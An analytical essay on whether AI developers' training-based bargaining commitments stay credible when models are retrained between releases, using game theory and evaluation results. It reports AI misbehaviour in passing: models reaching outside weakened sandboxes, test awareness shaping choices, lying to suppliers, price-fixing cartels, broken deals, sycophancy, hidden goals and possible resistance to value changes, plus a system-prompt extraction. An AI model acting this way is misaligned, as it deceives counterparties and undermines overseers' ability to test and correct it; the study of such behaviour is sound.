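# Retraining between model releases and the credibility of AI developers' commitments in conflict

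## Training as a way of committing in advance

Language models now negotiate contracts, procure supplies and resolve disputes for people and firms (*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, 2026). How a model responds to a threat or a poor offer depends largely on its training, which its developer controls. Developers usually shape this behavior by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. They can try to make a model refuse to give in to threats, retaliate when attacked, or hold out for a certain share of whatever is in dispute.

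A disposition is a lasting tendency of this sort, fixed by training and specific to a kind of situation. Rivals who know about it will take it into account, so it can work as a commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action, so that going back on it is impossible or brings a penalty. A commitment is credible when others have reason to expect the party to follow through.

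A commitment made through training can be revised, because developers release a new model every few months and may have trained the old disposition out of it. Economists have studied revisable commitments for decades, mostly those of firms, unions and states. Nobody seems to have modelled retraining in those terms, so applying their results to AI takes some inference.

### A threat that nobody would carry out

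*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that helps show why someone might want fewer options. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he retreats from the local market. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose retreating would cost Bob $300 and bring Alice $200, and the advertising would cost Bob $400.

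If Bob refuses, Alice can then either run the advertisements and lose $100 or drop the matter and lose nothing. The advertisements can no longer get her what she wanted, so she drops the matter. Bob can foresee this, so he stays in the market despite the threat.

Nash equilibrium, the most familiar solution concept in game theory, does not rule out empty threats. It requires only that each party's strategy be a best reply to the other's. Suppose Alice's strategy is to run the advertisements if Bob refuses, and Bob's is to retreat. Given her plan, Bob does better to retreat and lose $300 than to refuse and lose $400. Given that he retreats, her plan costs her nothing, because she never has to act on it. The two strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though Bob retreats only because of a threat that Alice would not carry out.

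Subgame perfection rules this out. It requires each player's strategy to be a best reply to the other's from every point the game could reach, including points after a threat has failed. Running the advertisements is not a best reply once Bob has refused, so the equilibrium in which he retreats is not subgame-perfect. In its research agenda on conflict between AI systems, the Effective Altruism Foundation concludes more generally that rational parties who meet only once never carry out threats of this kind. It cautions that people commonly turn down unfair splits of money at a cost to themselves, and that AI systems may pick up similar habits in training.

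The economist Thomas Schelling described the problem much earlier. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) distinguishes a threat to fight if attacked, which only communicates one's incentives to the other side, from a threat to do something one would never have an incentive to do. Someone who makes the second kind of threat does have an incentive to bind themselves to it beforehand. Reinhard Selten later formalized these ideas, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Schelling's award.

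Suppose Alice deposits her $100 with an advertising agency and gives it orders, which she can't revoke, to run the campaign unless Bob retreats. Bob will now lose $300 if he retreats and $400 if he doesn't. He retreats, and the agency returns the money without running the advertisements. Alice has gained $200 by giving up the power to cancel the campaign, which illustrates Schelling's point that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

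Alice's commitment can work without being perfectly binding. With the invented figures, Bob retreats if he thinks a refusal is more than 75 per cent likely to lead to the campaign, since three quarters of $400 is $300. His decision depends on his own estimate, so a commitment he does not know about is useless to Alice.

Bob can use the same device, but he has to show that he is committed to refusing before the threatener commits. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver has no control over the alarm and lock, which make it pointless to threaten the driver. If the target is already committed to refusing, a threatener who commits can only make the damage certain. But if the agency already has its irrevocable orders, Bob's refusal will only cause the advertisements to run.

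### Sending an agent who cannot concede

Most people have no irrevocable advertising agency to hand. Schelling's more practical suggestion is to send somebody else to bargain.

His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Saying that he won't go higher is useless, because the seller knows he would. Suppose instead that the buyer is an agent for a company whose board has authorised no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, the agent's offer of $16,000 is final. He doesn't need to be stubborn, or even a good negotiator, because he lacks the authority to agree to anything else.

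The commitment is credible only if the instructions are hard to change and the other side can see that they are. Schelling describes a similar case, in which a government negotiates under limits set by a legislature that will not reconvene in time to change them. The committee for the Nobel Prize (2005) gives a commercial example, in which a firm's owners appoint a manager with limited powers to negotiate.

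A trained model fits this arrangement closely. The developer is in the position of the board, training supplies the instructions, and the model negotiates. Because the developer has bound the model in advance, the model only has to behave as training has disposed it to when a threat arrives. It does not have to bind itself, or follow an unusual decision theory (a theory of rational choice) on which carrying out a failed threat is rational. Schelling's buyer, likewise, would be unable to pay $16,001 whatever theory he held. A theory of that kind might matter for an agent that reasons its way to every action from its own payoffs.

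*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) makes the same assumption in an economic model where people choose between an AI that can only cooperate and one that leaves them free to cheat, and each sees the other's choice before acting. The restricted AI needs no preferences of its own, and it makes a promise to cooperate believable without anyone having to judge its user's character. Its value falls when the other side sometimes fails to see which AI it faces. Rare failures of the restriction harm the user less than one might expect, because people inclined to cooperate still respond to the restriction they see, and the user occasionally regains the chance to cheat.

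Training has already produced dispositions towards threats, to some extent. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old when their paper appeared, to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it responded to ordinary threats. They wanted to deflect threats onto something harmless. They wrote 101 scenarios and used 69 for training and 32 for testing in each fine-tuning run. Fine-tuning matched the two kinds of response far better than a plain instruction in the prompt did, but it also had unwanted side effects on some other tests. In preliminary trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, and the researchers had to write more elaborate prompts to get varied behaviour. This hints that a flat refusal of threats may be one of the easier dispositions to instil, although choosing between "give in" and "not give in" in a written scenario is very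 different from acting in a real dispute.

Making such a commitment visible to the other side is harder. The literature on "strategic delegation" covers principals who send agents whose incentives differ from their own, such as a manager whose job is to keep the firm in a market regardless of profits. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä applies this idea to AI and notes that the agent's altered incentives must be credible. If the agent is as opaque as the party that sent it, delegation may achieve little. Leskelä's partial remedy is to train an agent for a single negotiation and let the other side watch the training.

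Experiments with people offer only loose support. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews studies in which participants acted through programmed agents, and interprets this as a form of commitment because participants could not change course mid-game. In one of these studies, people bargained more fairly when they used agents. *Strategic delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) reports experiments with an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. But there, proposers got more when they used a delegate even though the delegate could not serve as a commitment, so a better deal through an agent is weak evidence that commitment was the cause.

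### Two developers and ten units

An invented game shows what a developer can gain by committing in advance through training. Developers A and B each train a model to be either yielding or tough, and the two models then have to divide 10 units of something valuable. Two yielding models split the units equally. A tough model gets 7 against a yielding one, which gets 3. Two tough models fight and destroy all 10 units.

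| A's payoff, B's payoff | B's model is yielding | B's model is tough |
|---|---|---|
| **A's model is yielding** | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **A's model is tough** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda uses the same game to model parties deciding whether to commit to a threat.

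Suppose A releases a tough model and B learns of it before training its own. B would get 3 by training a yielding model and 0 by training a tough one, so it trains a yielding model and A gets 7. If A had released a yielding model instead, B would have trained a tough one, getting 7 rather than 5 and leaving A with 3. A therefore gets 4 units more by going first with a tough model than with a yielding one. The same holds for B if it goes first.

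Being tough helps only if the other side knows about it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a driver in a game of Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car for the other driver to see. A driver who removed it secretly would just crash, because the other driver would not know to swerve. Schelling imagines bargainers who commit by letter. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, which binds them both to incompatible demands. Similarly, two developers that each train a tough model without knowing that the other is doing so end up in the bottom right-hand corner of the table. This is the central risk in what writers on AI call a commitment race.

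When B is unsure about A's model, its choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to A's model being tough. A yielding model earns B an average of 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 2*p*, and a tough one earns 7(1 − *p*), or 7 − 7*p*. Yielding is better when 5 − 2*p* > 7 − 7*p*, or *p* > 0.4. A therefore only has to get B's estimate above 40 per cent, rather than to certainty, and keep it there until the models meet.

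### The power to retrain

The difficulty is keeping the model tough. Suppose B ignores A's announcement and releases a tough model of its own. A gets 0 if it leaves its model alone and 3 if it retrains it to yield, so A retrains if there is time. A is in the same position as Alice after Bob has refused, because the commitment was supposed to remove the option of backing down but didn't. B can foresee this. If B thinks that training works 90 per cent of the time but that A is 60 per cent likely to make its model yielding before the encounter, its estimate of meeting a tough model is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 per cent. That is below the threshold, so B does better to be tough.

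The directors in Schelling's example could change their minds too, but not for several months, and by then the house would have been sold. For a developer, the corresponding interval is the revision lag, the time between wanting to change a model's disposition and having the changed model in use. A developer with a tough model is committed to that model's behaviour during the lag. After that, a rival has to guess how the next release will behave, and the current one may be a poor guide. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that cooperative behaviour differs between generations of models as well as between companies.

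Developers have good reasons to keep the power to retrain their models. Anthropic publishes a list of hard constraints that no user or business building on its Claude models can unlock. One of them forbids Claude to clearly and substantially undermine Anthropic's ability to oversee and correct advanced AI models, which leaves the company free to revise Claude. This is sensible safety policy, because a model that resisted correction would be dangerous if its training had gone wrong. But it also makes Claude a weaker commitment device for Anthropic than a model nobody could alter.

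*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how the two aims conflict. Some commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions to machines. Its example is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", the Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership was incapacitated. Once triggered, it would have left little chance to call off the attack.

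Retraining is not always a decision that a developer takes alone, however, and three cases are easily confused.

In a unilateral revision, the developer alone changes the disposition, through fine-tuning, new instructions or replacement. A does this when it gives up a fight worth 0 for a share worth 3.

A developer may also revise the arrangement together with its agent, which matters when the agent has a stake of its own. In Schelling's example, a house buyer commits himself by betting a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller can try to undo the commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. An AI agent with its own goals might likewise have to agree to a change, or might want something in return. Developers have little reason to bargain with present models, so for now this case mostly amounts to the developer revising the arrangement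 alone. That may change, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the question of whether AI agents will let humans alter their preferences.

Finally, A and B may revise their models together. If both have released tough models and are getting nothing, they can agree to replace them with yielding ones and get 5 each. Economists call a change renegotiation if every party accepts it because each does at least as well as it would without the change. The term also covers a deal between a developer and its agent. An arrangement between rivals is, roughly, renegotiation-proof if they cannot escape its punishments by renegotiating.

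A change may benefit a developer that makes it alone even when no joint change would benefit both developers, and the reverse is also possible. When both deployed models are yielding, A gains 2 units by switching alone to a tough one, but no joint change would leave both developers better off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game behind Ao and Wu's model, two parties who are both cheating each lose by stopping alone and gain by stopping together. A developer that would not drop a commitment on its own may therefore still drop it in a bargain with its agent or its rival. Each kind of revision requires the consent of different parties, so each needs a separate test of whether those parties would gain from it.

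## What a developer can change between releases

A developer that wants to drop a trained commitment can give the same model new instructions or tools, bring back an earlier version, train the model further, or replace it with a new one. New instructions can take effect within hours, while a new model takes months. These four methods also differ in how easily a rival could notice them.

### New instructions and rollbacks

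OpenAI used the two fastest methods in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic (too eager to please). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's first message, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

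New instructions don't change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so they have to work against a trained disposition that is still there. The best figures on how well they do so come from tests of sandbox escape, not bargaining. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Anthropic's models routine tasks in a sandbox they had deliberately weakened, with something useful left outside it. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the models reached outside 68 to 96 per cent less often when their instructions described the sandbox and listed six rules. With those instructions, the recent models did so in about 2 per cent of cases or fewer, but Claude Mythos 5, which dates from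 June 2026, still did so in nearly a quarter.

By analogy, a developer that suddenly wanted its tough model to yield could probably achieve much of that change with a new prompt, but how much would depend on the model's training. Newer models are not always easier to steer. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cites experiments on dishonesty in which newer models resisted corrective measures more than older ones did.

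A filter may be more thorough than a prompt because it can block an action whatever the model is disposed to do. Anthropic already uses a filter called auto mode for other purposes, to check an agent's commands before they run. A similar filter could stop a tough model from retaliating without changing the model.

Anyone who writes an agent's instructions can mention a deadline, and even a detail like that can change how a model behaves in a conflict. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Against the other models, Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 won none of four without a deadline and six of eight with one. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the reversal.

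A developer can easily change a model's instructions, and outsiders usually can't see them. GPT-4o's instructions did become public. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its system prompt, which he then compared with the one in use after the rollback. The programmer Simon Willison posted the differences publicly. Anyone could talk to GPT-4o, but a rival may have no such access to an agent that negotiates in private.

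A rollback also changes the weights, so it removes the unwanted training rather than just counteracting it. It brings back a model that rivals have already dealt with, which makes its behaviour easier to predict. But it can only restore a disposition that an earlier version had, so a developer whose past releases were all tough cannot use a rollback to get a yielding model.

### Further training and new models

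In the year to May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, about one every ten weeks. Each involved new post-training. In post-training, the company trains the model on examples of ideal responses and then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, has specialists try the model by hand, checks for safety problems and gives the update to a small number of users.

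OpenAI did not say how much this work cost. It admitted that it had not announced the April update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that it had said too little in its release notes. The model kept the same name, and a rival would have had to infer most of the changes from the model's behaviour. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

Entirely new models also arrive quickly. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Version 5 came out on June 9, 2026, the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Version 5.1 followed on September 1, 84 days later, and version 5.2 on November 9, after another 69 days (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's Opus 5, whose *System Card* (2026) is dated July 24, came about eight weeks after Opus 4.8.

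These gaps are only a rough guide to the revision lag. If the next model is nearly finished when the developer changes its mind, the new disposition may not appear until the release after that. But a developer in a hurry could update the existing model.

Rivals can easily see that a developer has released a new model, but they may have trouble learning how its dispositions have changed. Developers publish long reports on their models, called system cards, and let outside organisations test some of the models. But the tested model may differ from the one released. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the evaluation group METR received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that this version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

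### How much successive versions differ

The changes a developer makes between releases matter to a rival mainly if they alter how the model behaves in a conflict. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* provides the broadest evidence on whether behavior differs between versions. It compares 25 models in 38 games, several of which are forms of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

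| Model line | Share of cooperative choices in successive generations |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | GPT-4o: 50.3%; GPT-4.1: 38.5%; GPT-5: 6.3% |
| Google's Flash models | Gemini 2.0: 8.3%; Gemini 2.5: 28.5%; Gemini 3: 56.8% |
| Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models | Claude 4.5 and 4.6: all between 69.0% and 71.5% |

The study's main figure for OpenAI is a fall in the cooperation rate from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, but that compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, so the fall may be confined to OpenAI's small models. The evidence on the larger models is weaker, though, because they played only against fixed strategies, once per pairing, whereas the small models also played each other and played each pairing five times.

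A commitment to retaliate depends on how a model responds when the other side cheats. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 12.5 per cent of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 6.1 per cent after its opponent had cheated. An opponent had little reason to treat it well, because the model would probably cheat either way. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash were 83.6 and 0.3 per cent. It rewarded cooperation and almost never forgave cheating, which is close to the harsh strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. Google's Flash line acquired something like a credible punishment within two generations, apparently without anyone planning it.

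How often a model cooperates is a poor predictor of how hard it bargains. When models played one another, they demanded between 32 and 51 per cent of what was on offer, regardless of how cooperative they were elsewhere. A rival who wants to know whether a new release will hold out for 7 units out of 10 has to test its bargaining directly.

Smaller studies find more continuity, at least at Anthropic. In *Large language models converge*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 56.3 and 56.9 per cent of final rounds, when nobody can punish cheating any more. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models produced Prisoner's Dilemma strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, as older models had in an earlier study. Claude 4.6 closely matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its aggressive strategies never cooperated with one another and cooperated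 about 30 per cent of the time with cooperative ones. Google's models differed more. Aggressive strategies from Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated with each other 8 per cent of the time, and those from Gemini 3.1 Pro 41 per cent. Flash and Pro are different sizes of model, so the gap is not purely due to generation. But a firm that moved its "aggressive" agent from 2.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro would have ended up with a much more cooperative agent.

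*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) also compares two generations of models and finds that overall cooperation rates were more alike in the newer one. This seems inconsistent with the wide gaps in the table, though the two studies tested different models. The newer models still differed in the final round, where Claude 4.6 kept cooperating with generous partners, GPT-5.2 reliably cheated, and Gemini 3 did one or the other depending on circumstances. A rival who knows which model it faces could therefore time its own cheating, but would have to work out the timing again after each release.

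Payne saw "striking parallels" between how models played his simulated nuclear crises and how earlier models had played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in a study where he and a colleague had them make nearly 32,000 decisions. This is a judgement about style of play across different games, so it can't show how much any one developer's models changed.

Changes between versions can also reverse. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has them run simulated vending businesses and make as much money as they can. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels than Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and that the company found none of the deception those models had used. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5. It lied to a supplier about a competitor's lower quote, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, and formed price-fixing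 cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Fable 5 belonged to a different and more powerful line, so it did not replace Opus 4.8, but a supplier who had learned to trust Opus 4.8's quotes would have been wrong to trust Fable 5's.

Small differences between versions may be noise, because the same version often gives different answers to the same question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. They asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options each time. On questions about escalation, all five answers matched only 43 per cent of the time. A rival who asks a new release only once how it would respond to an attack therefore learns very little from the answer.

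### Training a disposition in or out

The clearest measured shift is in how often models used credentials or files from outside their sandbox, which fell by more than nine tenths in five months. Across more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 did this 39 per cent of the time, Mythos 5.1 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

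O'Rahilly and Kaviani's own measure is narrower and counts only uses that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports rates of 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5, 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. The recent models had learned not to misuse what they found, but they still looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios.

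To change this behaviour, Anthropic added relevant examples to its supervised training and to some of its reinforcement learning. O'Rahilly told Wired that this could be a main reason for the improvement, but he and Kaviani cannot fully explain the drop. One difficulty is that the newer models' responses more often raise the possibility of a test. According to Clubic, this happened in 43 to 67 per cent of scenarios for the four recent models, against 29 and 36 per cent for the two older ones.

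The forum writer cheema (2026) makes a similar point about Anthropic's broader audits in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect on those choices. If the model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, the new disposition is weaker in ordinary use than the tests suggest. The same would apply to a model that resisted threats only when it thought they were part of an exercise.

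There is less evidence about bargaining itself. Oesterheld and colleagues changed GPT-3.5's responses to threats by fine-tuning, but they tested it on the same kind of written scenarios they had used for training. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains negotiation into a model's weights, whereas most earlier attempts relied on prompts or outside software. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers train a current model to hold out, retrain it to yield, and then check whether any of the toughness remains in unfamiliar disputes. Without such an experiment, it is hard to know how completely a developer can undo a commitment by retraining.

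Developers can be quite selective about what they train. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic held back certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Anthropic says this did not affect related abilities, including work as a coding agent.

But training also changes dispositions that nobody meant to change. The sycophancy in GPT-4o came from several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and OpenAI believes that the adjustments together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Mythos 5.1 improved on its predecessor in the sandbox tests but was "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", according to Anthropic's system card. It more often followed instructions to lie. Opus 4.8, which bargained more honestly, made less money than its predecessors in Andon Labs'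 simulation.

Retraining can change a model in ways the developer did not intend. A developer trying to make a model more pleasant to talk to could remove its tough disposition without anyone having chosen to back down. A rival that meets the softer model cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether the developer has given in or made a mistake. If it was a mistake, the developer may correct it in the next release or roll the model back overnight.

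### What a developer cannot take back

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using that version indefinitely. Meta has published the weights of LLaMA 3.3 70B, which, oddly, cooperated more often in the cooperation games after its opponents defected (22.2 per cent of the time) than after they cooperated (14.3 per cent). Meta can release a better model, but it can't correct the copies that other people hold. Whoever runs a copy can still fine-tune it, so publication mostly moves the power to revise a model's disposition from the developer to the user.

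Even when a developer keeps the weights private, old versions tend to stay in use because customers have reasons to prefer them. Opus 4.8 remained available when Fable 5 came out, and the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it was cheaper and faster. It was still in use in November. According to Help Net Security, Opus 4.8 answers cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2's safeguards block, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. Someone dealing with "Fable 5.2" may therefore encounter three sets of dispositions, depending on the subject.

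A model might also resist a change to its values, and this would be hard to notice if the model hid its goals. One model in an Anthropic experiment hid its goals without being trained to, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*.

### Lag, cost and visibility

Applying the economic theories of revisable commitments requires three quantities. The first is the revision lag, the time it takes to change a commitment. It depends on the fastest method that works well enough, so the time between releases can greatly overstate it. A developer might need two or three months to replace a tough model but only an evening to instruct it to back down. If that instruction worked three times out of four, a rival would have to allow for a 75% chance that the developer could reverse the commitment overnight.

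The second is the withdrawal cost, which includes the expense of the change and whatever the developer loses by no longer being committed. The expense is lowest at a new release, when the developer is already paying for training and testing, so leaving out an old disposition adds little. In the middle of a model's life, the same change would require either a separate round of training or a rollback that loses every improvement made since. A new prompt avoids both, but the result is less reliable.

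The third is visibility to rivals, who need to know the model's current disposition and when it has changed. Asking the model is unlikely to help. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes another of Andon Labs' simulations, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Testing works better when the change is large. In 20 scenarios like those in the sandbox tests, a rival could expect about eight violations from Mythos 5 and fewer than one from Mythos 5.2. But the rival would need roughly 100,000 trials of each model to distinguish a cooperation rate of 56.3 per cent from one of 56.9 per cent. It would also need access to the agent as the developer deploys it, with the same private instructions and filters.

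## How far a disposition binds until the next release

A developer that can change its model without anyone's consent might still keep a threat in place because dropping it would be expensive or would damage its reputation. If neither reason applies, only the revision lag binds the developer to the threat.

Suppose developer A has trained its model to fight any rival that challenges its share of a market, but once challenged, fighting leaves A worse off than yielding. Suppose also that A can retrain the model instantly and for free, and that the dispute will last a known number of rounds. In the last round, fighting can't influence what anyone does later, so A responds to a challenge by retraining its model to yield. In the round before, A knows it will yield in the last round whatever happens now, so it has nothing to gain by fighting and yields in this round too. The same reasoning, which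 game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round. The rival can also reason this way, so it challenges A in the first round.

Economists call such a threat time-inconsistent, because A wants to be bound before the challenge but no longer wants to be once it has come. This argument holds only if the dispute has a last round. If the dispute might always continue, A could hold out to preserve its reputation for doing so, but then that reputation, rather than A's training, would deter its rivals.

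### What a lag adds

Now suppose that retraining takes *L* rounds. A orders it as soon as the challenge begins, but until the new model arrives the old one keeps fighting, whether A likes it or not. In this invented example, the challenger loses *h* in each round of fighting. Once the model yields, it gains *g* per round for ever. With a discount factor of δ per round, the challenge is worth

−*h*(1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)) + *g*(δ^L + δ^(L+1) + …) = [*g*δ^L − *h*(1 − δ^L)] / (1 − δ)

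This is negative when δ^L is below *h*/(*g* + *h*), and the challenge is then not worth making. If *L* is zero, δ^L is 1 and the challenge is always worth making. If *g* equals *h*, δ^L must be below one half, which requires *L* to be at least 69 rounds when δ is 0.99.

In the game over ten units, B gets 3 units per round by yielding to A's tough model. If B challenges instead, it loses those 3 units each round until A backs down, and then it gets 7, a gain of 4. A's lag would have to be at least 85 rounds to deter the challenge. If B's loss from fighting were three times what it stood to gain, 29 rounds would be enough. A developer can therefore make up for a short lag with a harsher disposition, but the fight will be worse if deterrence fails.

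### Rounds and calendar time

If the two agents meet hourly, 69 rounds take just under three days; if they meet daily, they take 69 days, the same as the gap between Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Frequent meetings strengthen a disposition by fitting more rounds of fighting into the lag between releases, while fast retraining weakens it by shortening that lag.

This assumes that δ stays at 0.99 however short the rounds are. That is reasonable if the discount reflects what can happen in a round, such as a 1 per cent chance that each deal is the last. It is wrong if the challenger discounts the future only because of interest, which depends on the time that passes and not on the number of deals. *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, I* (Maskin and Tirole, 1988) writes the discount factor as exp(−*rT*), where *r* is the interest rate and *T* the time between periods. If the agents meet twice as often,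 *T* halves and *L* doubles, so δ^L stays the same. With *g* equal to *h* and interest at 5 per cent a year, the lag would have to be almost 14 years to deter the challenger.

A lag of a few weeks can therefore deter a rival whose opportunity will soon be gone, but it does very little to deter a patient rival that expects to enjoy its gains for years.

Uncertainty about the lag also helps the challenger. If the new model is equally likely to arrive in any round, the average lag has to exceed 99 rounds, not 69, to deter the challenger, because it gains more from an early arrival than it loses from a late one. A quick but unreliable method of changing the model helps the challenger even more. Suppose again that an overnight change of instructions makes A's model yield three times out of four. A challenger that intends to see the fight through will then go ahead unless *h* is more than about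 three times *g*, however long full retraining would take.

The challenger may also be able to choose when to challenge. Suppose A can change its model only at the next release, 100 rounds away. A challenger that starts now must fight for 100 rounds, while one that waits until just before the release fights for only one and gets the same gains from the same date. So the challenger waits, and A's threat protects A only until the release.

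A's main defence is that it must settle the new model's disposition some time before the release. If it does so 30 rounds ahead, the challenger must fight for at least 30 rounds to affect the decision. When *g* equals *h* and δ is 0.99, the challenge is still worthwhile with a lag of 30 rounds but not with a lag of 70. The relevant lag is the shortest one the challenger can arrange, which may be much shorter than the average time between releases.

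Waiting for the next release does not help a challenger whose opportunity will disappear before then. Waiting is also less useful when a developer updates its models at irregular, unannounced times, because the challenger cannot easily tell when the next change will come.

### Firms that commit for a short time

Maskin and Tirole built a theory of competition on commitments like these. They define a firm as committed to an action if it cannot change that action for some period, possibly brief, during which other firms might act. In their simplest model, two firms take turns, and each choice stays fixed for two periods. They look for Markov perfect equilibria, in which a firm's strategy depends only on what its rival is currently committed to, so reputation is left out, as it is in the lag calculation.

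Their first application is a market with room for only one profitable firm. The incumbent keeps the other firm out by installing large capacity. An entrant that matched this capacity would lose money for one period, until the incumbent could withdraw, and would then have the market to itself. The condition for deterring entry is the same as in the lag calculation with *L* set to 1.

As the commitment gets shorter, δ rises and the incumbent needs more capacity to deter entry. Three cases with invented figures illustrate this using Maskin and Tirole's formula. In each, the price is 1 minus total capacity and the only production cost is a fixed 0.15 per period.

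| Situation | Incumbent's capacity | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| No threat of entry | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| Threat of entry, δ = 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.052 |
| Threat of entry, δ = 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.006 |

The incumbent still keeps its rival out in the last case, but doing so uses up nearly all the profit from being alone in the market.

Only part of this carries over to AI. A developer needs a harsher threat when the lag between releases is short than when it is long. But an incumbent pays for capacity even if nobody enters, whereas a developer loses little from a model's disposition to fight until someone tests it. A developer might therefore keep more of the benefit than Maskin and Tirole's incumbent does, but run a greater risk if a rival misjudges the disposition.

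The result also depends on which equilibrium the firms are in. The figures above come from the only equilibrium in which both firms follow the same strategy. When fixed costs are large enough and the firms are patient, there are two others. In each, one firm never enters and the other earns the full monopoly profit, no matter how short its commitment is. So if everyone expects one side to give way, even a brief commitment can be enough for the other side to prevail.

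A longer commitment can be a disadvantage. Maskin and Tirole's *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* applies the same approach to firms that compete on price. A firm that cannot change its price cannot win back customers when a rival undercuts it, so firms in this model want the shortest possible contracts. In the capacity model, by contrast, the incumbent would like to commit forever. By analogy, the developer of a tough model gains from slow retraining, while the developer of a model that cooperates unconditionally might need to change it quickly. Quick retraining is less urgent for a model like Gemini 3 Flash, which stops cooperating by itself when the other side cheats.

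### Staggered and simultaneous releases

Maskin and Tirole first assume that firms take turns. They then let firms in the price model move whenever they are not committed to a price, and find that the firms still end up taking turns. Firms that set prices at the same time earn almost nothing, so either one gains by waiting a period so that they alternate.

Taking turns can help both sides if their interests coincide. Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, study games in which both players always receive the same payoff. For example, suppose two developers each train their models to use one of two procedures for settling disputes. Each developer gets 10 if both use the better procedure, 4 if both use the worse one, and nothing if they differ.

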